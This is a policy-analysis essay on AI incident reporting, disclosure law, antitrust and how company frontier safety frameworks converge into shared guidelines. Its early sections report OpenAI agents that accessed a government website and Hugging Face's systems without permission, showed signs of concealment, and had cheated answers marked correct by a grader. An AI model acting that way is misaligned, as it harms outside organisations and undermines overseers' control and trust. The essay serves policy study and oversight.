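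These deadlines address only part of the delay. Most of the 19 cases occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It added four cases in October, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. A promise to publish within six days of a review doesn't help OpenAI discover incidents sooner, so better monitoring would probably have shortened the delay more than faster publication.

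Some of the cases contain lessons that a competitor can use. In one, an agent downloaded hospital data from a government website without permission, and the model OpenAI used to grade the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in a September essay that this is how cheating spreads, because training rewards whatever the grader misses. Any developer that uses automated graders can check whether its own make the same mistake. OpenAI said it had improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work.

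The total of 19 is of little use for comparing OpenAI with other developers. A company that looks harder finds more incidents, and OpenAI decides which ones to list on its page. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, but the companies have no common rule on what to count. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards.

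### The Hugging Face breach under California law

Hugging Face voluntarily disclosed the breach to the public on July 16, and OpenAI voluntarily announced five days later that its models were responsible.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

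Neither statement, as Mission Local reported it, went through the legal definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had done so in July. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as one of four kinds of event. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

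The remaining kind of event involves a model that deceives its developer. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

1. **The model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents might simply have used every means available to finish their task. Outside investigators later found signs of concealment, which makes the condition easier to meet.
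2. **This happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was measuring hacking ability in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The breach arguably meets this condition too.
3. **The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, since the breach was a long way from the mass injury or damage that the law has in mind.

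Their analysis makes the officials' conclusion defensible, but it also reveals a problem with the definition. A report might help the state find out whether an agent was deceptive and how much it increased a catastrophic risk, but no one is required to send one until someone already knows both. Even then, the company has to supply little more than the date and a short summary.

San Francisco Public Press reported that California's legislators had weakened a requirement to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. New York's bill at that time covered incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, but by July 2026 New York was using the same definition as California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim.

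In August OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training or evaluating a model, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted one expert who thought such rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. The proposal could still be good, but legislators should probably ask those competitors what it would cost them.

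### The same breach under EU rules

OpenAI did notify European Union authorities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company has five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

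The breach therefore fit the EU rules more clearly than California's. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, found that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn across the industry. As a result, an official in Brussels could know about one company's failure while another company is about to repeat it. The Next Web also noted that the wiki episode fits none of the EU's categories cleanly, since the agents caused no obvious security breach and no measurable harm.

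Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face breach, but on terms that OpenAI set. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research looked at activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report helped other developers understand what the agents did, but was less useful for learning which safeguards should have stopped the agents or how early somebody should have acted.

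### Compulsory reports of near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The breach harmed Hugging Face, but compared with the disasters in California's law, it was closer to a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both actual harm and near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. If a law leaves out near misses, the authorities will receive reports only about events they would probably have heard of anyway.

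GovAI wants the law to cover them. Its seven recommendations are:

1. **Require reports of near misses**, as well as of actual harm.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The Hugging Face breach happened before OpenAI had released one of the models involved.
3. **Require independent investigations** of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** The owner of a website may see an intrusion without knowing which company to call.
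5. **Specify which data developers must keep**, so that investigators still have records to examine.
6. **Try out safe harbours**, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
7. **Follow up.** Developers would have to plan repairs, authorities would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

The last recommendation does the most to help competitors learn from each other's failures, but it depends on several of the others. An authority can't pass on the cause of a failure if nobody investigated it or the developer has deleted the records.

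GovAI bases its argument for mandatory reporting partly on how recent incidents became public. People learned of them from independent researchers, the companies involved, the victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about near misses when disclosure is voluntary, and in the wiki episode, even a company with a disclosure page left one out.

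The FMF prefers voluntary channels for events below the threshold for formal reports. It argues that broad duties could overwhelm an authority with minor alerts, vague duties would lead companies to report different things, and short deadlines could produce reports before anyone knows the cause. Its best argument is that reporting duties could discourage the sharing that already takes place. A company's lawyers may advise researchers not to tell a competitor about a strange test result if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report it.

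The FMF's members have an interest in keeping any new duty small because they would have to obey it, but the danger they describe is real. A law could reduce it by stating that the duty to report depends only on the event, and never on whether a company shared information with a competitor. The volume of reports is also manageable if most are short. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which companies could anonymise and combine, and immediate notice only when officials may need to act.

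Voluntary sharing seems less likely to get companies to disclose their own failures. The FMF's agreement may work well for jailbreaks, because a company that shares one can expect useful information in return, but it can expect less for disclosing an embarrassing failure of its own monitoring. Requiring companies to report a few well-defined near misses, such as any unauthorised access by an agent to another organisation's systems, would cover the Hugging Face case without anyone having to judge whether the agent was deceptive. Companies could continue to share odd test results and unexplained behaviour voluntarily.

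### How aviation does it

Airlines faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to pass the warning to other airlines' crews.

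The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a confidential reporting programme. It soon became clear that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a description of something that went wrong or nearly did.
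2. Specialists read the report and may call the sender with questions.
3. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender.
4. It adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

In return, the FAA generally waives the sender's penalty for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and have not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented or how common any hazard is, because people choose what to report.

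The FMF can fairly cite aviation in support of voluntary reporting of near misses. But NASA, which runs aviation's voluntary system, is neither an airline nor an association of airlines, and it makes its lessons public. The system also supplements compulsory reporting of accidents and some serious incidents. Aviation therefore supports combining compulsory reporting with a voluntary system run by an independent body, more than it supports a private exchange among the largest companies.

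Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can describe an error without revealing who made it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and an informed reader might identify one from a brief description of a test. Individual employees would be easier to protect than companies. An AI version of NASA's reporting system could accept reports from engineers who saw a near miss at work, but its staff would have to leave out more detail than NASA does, so competitors would learn less from each report.

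### Liability, secrets and attackers

Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording problems. According to an article from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies gather complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws but avoid calling them incidents. Those records can help a company improve its own product, but they are less likely to reach a competitor or an authority because nobody has labelled them as something to report.

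Legal action against OpenAI may discourage other companies from disclosing their own safety failures. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and on November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it. The state blames the breach on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes an allegation that OpenAI built agents without adequate monitoring. Silence might not have helped OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already discovered the breach, but a company whose near miss has no outside victim may decide not to mention it.

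The usual proposal is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested in 2024 that the law protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. This protection would have to be narrow, because if a report excused the careless act itself, a company could injure someone and escape the consequences by reporting it. A better rule might bar the report as evidence in court but let people prove the same facts in other ways.

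Trade secrets are a problem because a useful account of a failure reveals how a company works. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's early statements left unanswered, including how secure the test environment was, what incentives the agents had and how long the company took to detect the breach. A competitor needs some of these answers to fix its own tests, but they could also reveal details of unreleased models and training methods. The FMF's list of permitted uses is one way to deal with this, but a researcher who reads about a competitor's training method for safety purposes can't forget it afterward.

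Attackers can also learn from a good report. Computer security researchers normally warn the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. The researchers who found a flaw in DNA-order screening also warned suppliers before publishing. This works less well for jailbreaks. One prompt may defeat several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of them, and developers can't repair the open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. The FMF considers some tools too dangerous to publish and plans to share them only with trusted organisations.

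### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, such as price fixing. Companies that exchange jailbreaks don't obviously restrict competition, and their customers benefit if the products become safer. The legal risk grows when the companies go from discussing how to fix a flaw to discussing when each will release its next model, because a joint delay makes customers wait for a product they might have had sooner if the companies had competed.

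In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down AI development, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported. The complaint was about the companies' public statements on the pace of development, not the FMF's exchange of vulnerabilities, which is a less risky kind of cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press.

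Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents AI companies from cooperating on safety. Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful cooperation, citing the lack of a coordinated response to adversarial distillation. Bloomberg reports that the companies do share information about distillation, but they could warn one another about suspicious accounts and still be afraid to agree on a joint response. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

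In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber, a business lobby, suggested as one possible answer that no antitrust exemption is needed, because existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation of limited scope. It also asked whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators. Doing without an exemption seems sensible for the easier case of sharing vulnerabilities, because companies may not need one and it might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

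The large developers have not waited for guidance. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three hope to launch their planned standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies of that size can pay lawyers to check each exchange. Clear guidance would probably help smaller developers more, because they have no ready-made agreement to join and less money to draft one.

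## How company policies become common written guidelines

Developers can each fix a jailbreak when others warn them about it, but they need a written rule to agree in advance on what to do when a model gains a new dangerous ability. Companies publish their frontier AI frameworks and most of the revisions, so readers can trace how one company's rule becomes a common one.

### From one policy to twelve

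Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to guard it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what more capable models would need.

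Anthropic wanted competitors to copy the policy. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped such documents would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to test their models for severe risks, reduce those risks and publish how they would do so. Four more companies joined later.

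METR first compared the policies in August 2024, when it had three, and counted twelve by December 2025. Twenty companies had made the commitments by then, so at least eight of them had no policy on METR's list.

All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven address the theft of a model's parameters. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for more protection. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development. Only seven promise tests that try to bring out everything the model can do, which is important because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look safe. METR counted only whether each element was present, so a weak clause counts as much as a strong one.

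METR also publishes example framework drafts, which it calls illustrative, for other developers. A small company can start from one of them, but copying a rule doesn't mean anyone has tried it on that company's product.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published a report series, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, describing what its six members' frameworks had in common. Under these frameworks, a developer typically first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. The FMF found growing agreement that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. It covered cyberattacks in more depth in a 2026 report on cyber risks.

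### One clause on biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) shows in unusual detail how company policies are drafted into a common guideline. The Forum compared its members' biological thresholds, discussed them with outside experts, and published wording that it described as an emerging consensus. An appendix reproduces the members' six original clauses, so readers can compare them with the common version.

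| Part of the clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon | FMF consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) | "Novice" actors with basic technical training | A "non-subject matter expert" | People with "limited scientific expertise" |
| How much help | "significantly assist" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "material uplift" | "significantly enabling" |
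| What they could do | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat |
| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Other public research or tools | "other available resources" |
| Time and money | Funding and up to a year | None given | None given | None given |

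The FMF's common clause covers attackers without expertise, the only kind of attacker on which it found full agreement. Several members also had thresholds for helping trained scientists or state weapons programmes. The FMF mentioned these as worth monitoring but left them out of the clause.

The common wording is stricter on one point than some members' own. It uses "or", so help with any one of the three activities is enough to meet the threshold, whereas Amazon's threshold requires help with both production and deployment. This difference is easy to lose when text is copied. The FMF's quotation from Anthropic's policy has "or", but METR quotes a passage from version 2.2 of the same policy that has "create/obtain and deploy".

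Anthropic and OpenAI had each named a year for the comparison, but the FMF loosened this to whatever resources are available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that untrained people score 20 out of 100 on a planning test with the internet of 2023, 60 with last year's chatbots, and 68 with a new model. The new model adds 48 points over the 2023 internet, which is clearly significant, but only 8 over last year's chatbots. A developer could release a model with a similarly small increase every year and never cross the threshold.

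The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" in its technical report. Fixing the baseline to one year prevents it, but that baseline may become unrealistic as the world changes, and a developer that keeps to it could fall behind competitors that don't. The Forum left the choice of baseline open.

The clause omits some details from the companies' policies. Amazon's "reliably" and a similar word in Meta's policy appear only in a list of things to consider, and Anthropic's assumptions about funding and time appear only in the appendix. Testers need these details because, for example, a beginner who fails in a weekend might succeed in a year.

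The consequence of reaching the threshold also changed. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using its threshold mainly to inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards. It reasons, fairly, that information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. But a company can accept the common threshold without promising to withhold any model.

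### Fitting more products, or being easier to check

Loose wording let companies with quite different products agree. A rule that required classifiers on every message would do little for open-weight models. The phrase "significantly enabling" can apply to any model, including future ones, and developers can keep it when they change their tests.

An outsider can't easily check it or use it to compare companies, because each developer decides for itself what is significant. Individual policies have the same weakness. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

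Anthropic's early experience shows that precise rules make it easier for outsiders to check a company's compliance. Its 2023 policy required a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company reported finishing one round three days late, which anyone with the dates could have noticed, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The company then extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had encouraged rushed testing. It also dropped a numerical safety margin for future growth in its models' abilities because its methods could not predict those abilities with enough confidence. Both changes are defensible, but they gave outsiders less to check.

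A precise test can also go out of date. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials finish. If the industry had written one of the quick tests into its common rule, companies could now prove that they complied without learning much about the risk.

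Some measures are precise but only loosely connected to harm. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged competitors to adopt perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is convenient for tracking general progress, but it doesn't directly measure whether a beginner could use the model to make a weapon.

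A reasonable compromise would keep the broad threshold and attach a dated test method. The method could specify the baseline year, the participants' training and time limit, and how much improvement counts as significant. Companies would replace the method when it stopped being informative, and auditors would know which version applied.

### Company frameworks and international standards

Other industries have had decades to work on this problem. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. It identifies what each side lacks at each stage of risk management. The main standards are ISO 31000, which is for any kind of organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which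 applies it to AI, but the memo also uses standards on product safety and medical devices.

| Stage | Gap in the company frameworks | Gap in the standards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising the work | Most are vague about staff and money | General standards don't explicitly cover channels for serious incidents, and rarely include outside testing | Make top managers responsible, separate them from overseers, and define when outside experts come in |
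| Setting criteria | Companies seldom justify their thresholds | They assume a known use, which a general-purpose model lacks | Explain each threshold and connect it to likelihood and severity |
| Identifying risks | Most start from a fixed list | Few people have tried their techniques on frontier AI | Define "risk" and its baseline, and search for new risks |
| Analysing risks | They rely heavily on model tests | They rarely use early warning signs to trigger deeper tests | Combine several methods and explain how the results add up |
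| Making the decision | They give little detail on how managers weigh the evidence | They leave the possible actions broad | Fix the options in advance, and assess risk before and after adding safeguards |
| Reducing the risk | They list safeguards but seldom explain how they will apply them | They rarely mention measures such as misuse filters or staged release | Justify the safeguards, measure their effect and assess the risk that remains |

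The second row applies to the biological clause. Aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a criterion that combines how bad an event is with how often it may happen. The phrase "significantly enabling" specifies neither severity nor likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues want companies to translate test results into estimates of real-world likelihood and severity, which would at least require them to reveal their assumptions.

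Aviation has records of millions of flights, but the FMF notes that AI developers who give numbers often depend on expert estimates instead of historical data. A numerical limit on biological risk could therefore look much more exact than it is. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years. Anthropic's (2026) version list shows four revisions to its policy between April and July 2026, which is too fast for any formal standard to keep up with.

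The memo proposes taking the structure from the standards and the AI-specific thresholds and safeguards from the companies. This seems sensible, because the duty to define risk or justify a threshold doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. The researchers compared only documents, and they acknowledge that companies may do internally some of what their frameworks omit. Several frameworks have changed since the comparison.

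### Can a common minimum rise?

One objection is that competitors who write a rule by consensus may only record what they all already do. The biological threshold fits this objection because the FMF found it by looking for the overlap between six existing policies, so its members probably had to change very little. METR's counts also fit, since every company promises accountability, which can take many forms, but a third of them give no conditions for halting development.

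A written minimum can still be useful if companies raise it later, and some evidence suggests that written policies lead companies to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic says that it developed its input and output classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, and that some other companies then introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and its competitors might have built the classifiers anyway because they faced the same risk.

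OpenAI provides a stronger example of a company going beyond its written policy. In August 2026 it found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed:

- The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
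- It extended monitoring to all such training, and to evaluations with tools, for models above a certain capability. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.
- It accepted a considerable cost. The monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

The existing framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the written threshold had some effect. But OpenAI also acted because of the Hugging Face breach, and concluded that it needed to go further than the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. The breach may have done more than consensus to raise the minimum safeguards.

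OpenAI then tried to turn its experience into guidance for others. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, proposed a starting point for shared standards. Both are still one company's proposals, much as the RSP was in 2023.

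Companies have also narrowed their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through other rules (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, but a consensus limited to the risks in both companies' frameworks would now leave it out.

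A month later, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that dangerous access was more likely to spread through a universal jailbreak than through a stolen model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, and outsiders had little way to tell whether it did so because its analysis had improved or because the change was convenient.

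### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The largest weakening of a policy came from Anthropic, which had started the process. Its original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old text, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such commitment.

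Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic won't promise to do alone. For a model that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Under the industry list, every developer should provide a strong argument that its users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

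Anthropic gave several reasons:

1. **Competition.** If one developer paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
2. **Unclear thresholds.** The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a line, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act.
3. **Politics.** Governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped, and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
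4. **Feasibility.** Some of the strongest protections may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

An executive put the first reason more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

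*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. Williams and Freund worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's website, that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought competitors might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since many had modelled them on Anthropic's.

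Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably after studying it. They point out that the old promise was always conditional. From its second version, the RSP let Anthropic reduce its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have been so burdensome. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably not keep.

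That argument is persuasive about Anthropic's candour but less so about the effect on everyone else. Even a doubtful promise to pause gave employees, journalists and competitors grounds to criticise the company if it didn't pause. Under the new policy, they can instead examine the report on its models' risks that Anthropic has to publish every three to six months, and its roadmap of safety goals, which are public targets and not firm commitments.

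METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a goal for testing its own classifiers, about three months early. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had been met, which is the weakness Williams and Freund had identified.

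Thresholds have not become much easier to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing is about the overall rate of progress and the earlier statement is about a single model. But an outsider trying to enforce the rule would have had trouble saying which day it took effect.

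Anthropic has also held back products without a binding promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up. This counts against the prediction that it would never again let safety interfere with business. The pause doesn't replace the old commitment, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, says the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

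### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 includes a way for the common minimum to rise. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will also delay its own extremely capable models if all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, until it can match them. It will also delay if it has a clear lead, but only while the lead lasts.

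Some companies' policies allow their safeguards to depend on what other companies do. The Frontier Model Forum found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI confirms that this won't meaningfully increase the risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google has said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too.

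With promises like these, each company's safeguards can depend on what it expects the others to do. If each expects the others to keep strong safeguards, it has a reason to keep its own. If each suspects the others of cutting corners, all of them can relax their safeguards without breaking their policies. Reliable information about who is following the common text then matters more than the text itself, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which of its conditions applies.

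## What makes companies follow shared guidelines

A company that promises to match its competitors' safeguards needs somebody to check whether those competitors keep their word. Regulators, auditors, journalists, customers and insurers do some of this checking, but they differ in how much they can see inside a company and what they can do about a broken promise.

| Pressure | Who checks | What they can see | What follows a breach |
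|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator or attorney general | Documents that the law makes companies hand over, and more during an investigation | Fines or a lawsuit |
| Outside audit | A firm or nonprofit, usually hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | A critical report, which may stay private |
| Public pledge | Journalists, researchers, employees and competitors | Mostly what the company publishes or its staff reveal | Embarrassment, and sometimes a legal claim that the company misled people |
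| Customers | Purchasing and security staff | Certificates, answers to questionnaires and their own tests | A lost contract |
| Insurers | The staff who price policies and examine claims | Answers on the application, and records after a claim | A higher price, a narrower policy or an unpaid claim |

Pressure from customers mostly protects the customers themselves. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff will ask how the developer protects patient records, and can choose another developer if the answer is poor. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model helps strangers break into other hospitals. The people harmed are often not the developer's customers.

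An insurer has a wider interest than a customer, because it may have to pay when a developer harms someone who isn't a customer. It can require particular safeguards before it sells a policy, as insurers against cyberattacks often do. But an insurer only worries about harms that a court might hold the developer liable for, and it has few past disasters to base its prices on. A precise standard would help both customers and insurers, since a purchasing manager can ask for a certificate much more easily than judge a classifier.

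### How well companies kept an earlier pledge

Pledges are the easiest of these pressures to create, and researchers have measured how well companies kept some of them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, which sixteen companies eventually made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

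OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The rubric measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how companies behaved. They do strongly suggest that an outsider, including a competitor deciding whether to relax its own safeguards, often could not have known. The later Seoul commitments had a similar problem, since several companies that made them had no policy on METR's list.

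The biggest change since then is that California and the European Union have imposed legal duties covering some of the same promises, including the one on theft.

### Two laws that use the companies' own policies

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely heavily on documents that the companies write. The EU published a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for AI companies' staff, sets out the companies' duties in California and the EU. The table lists these duties, except incident reporting, and adds the maximum fine under the AI Act.

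| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Those with a model on the EU market that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, unless the EU's AI Office exempts them |
| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by an AI system, and loss of control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
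| Main documents | A frontier AI framework on the company's website, and regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use | A framework and model reports for the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Outside testing | The framework must describe how the company works with third parties | Independent evaluators test new models, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer |
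| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

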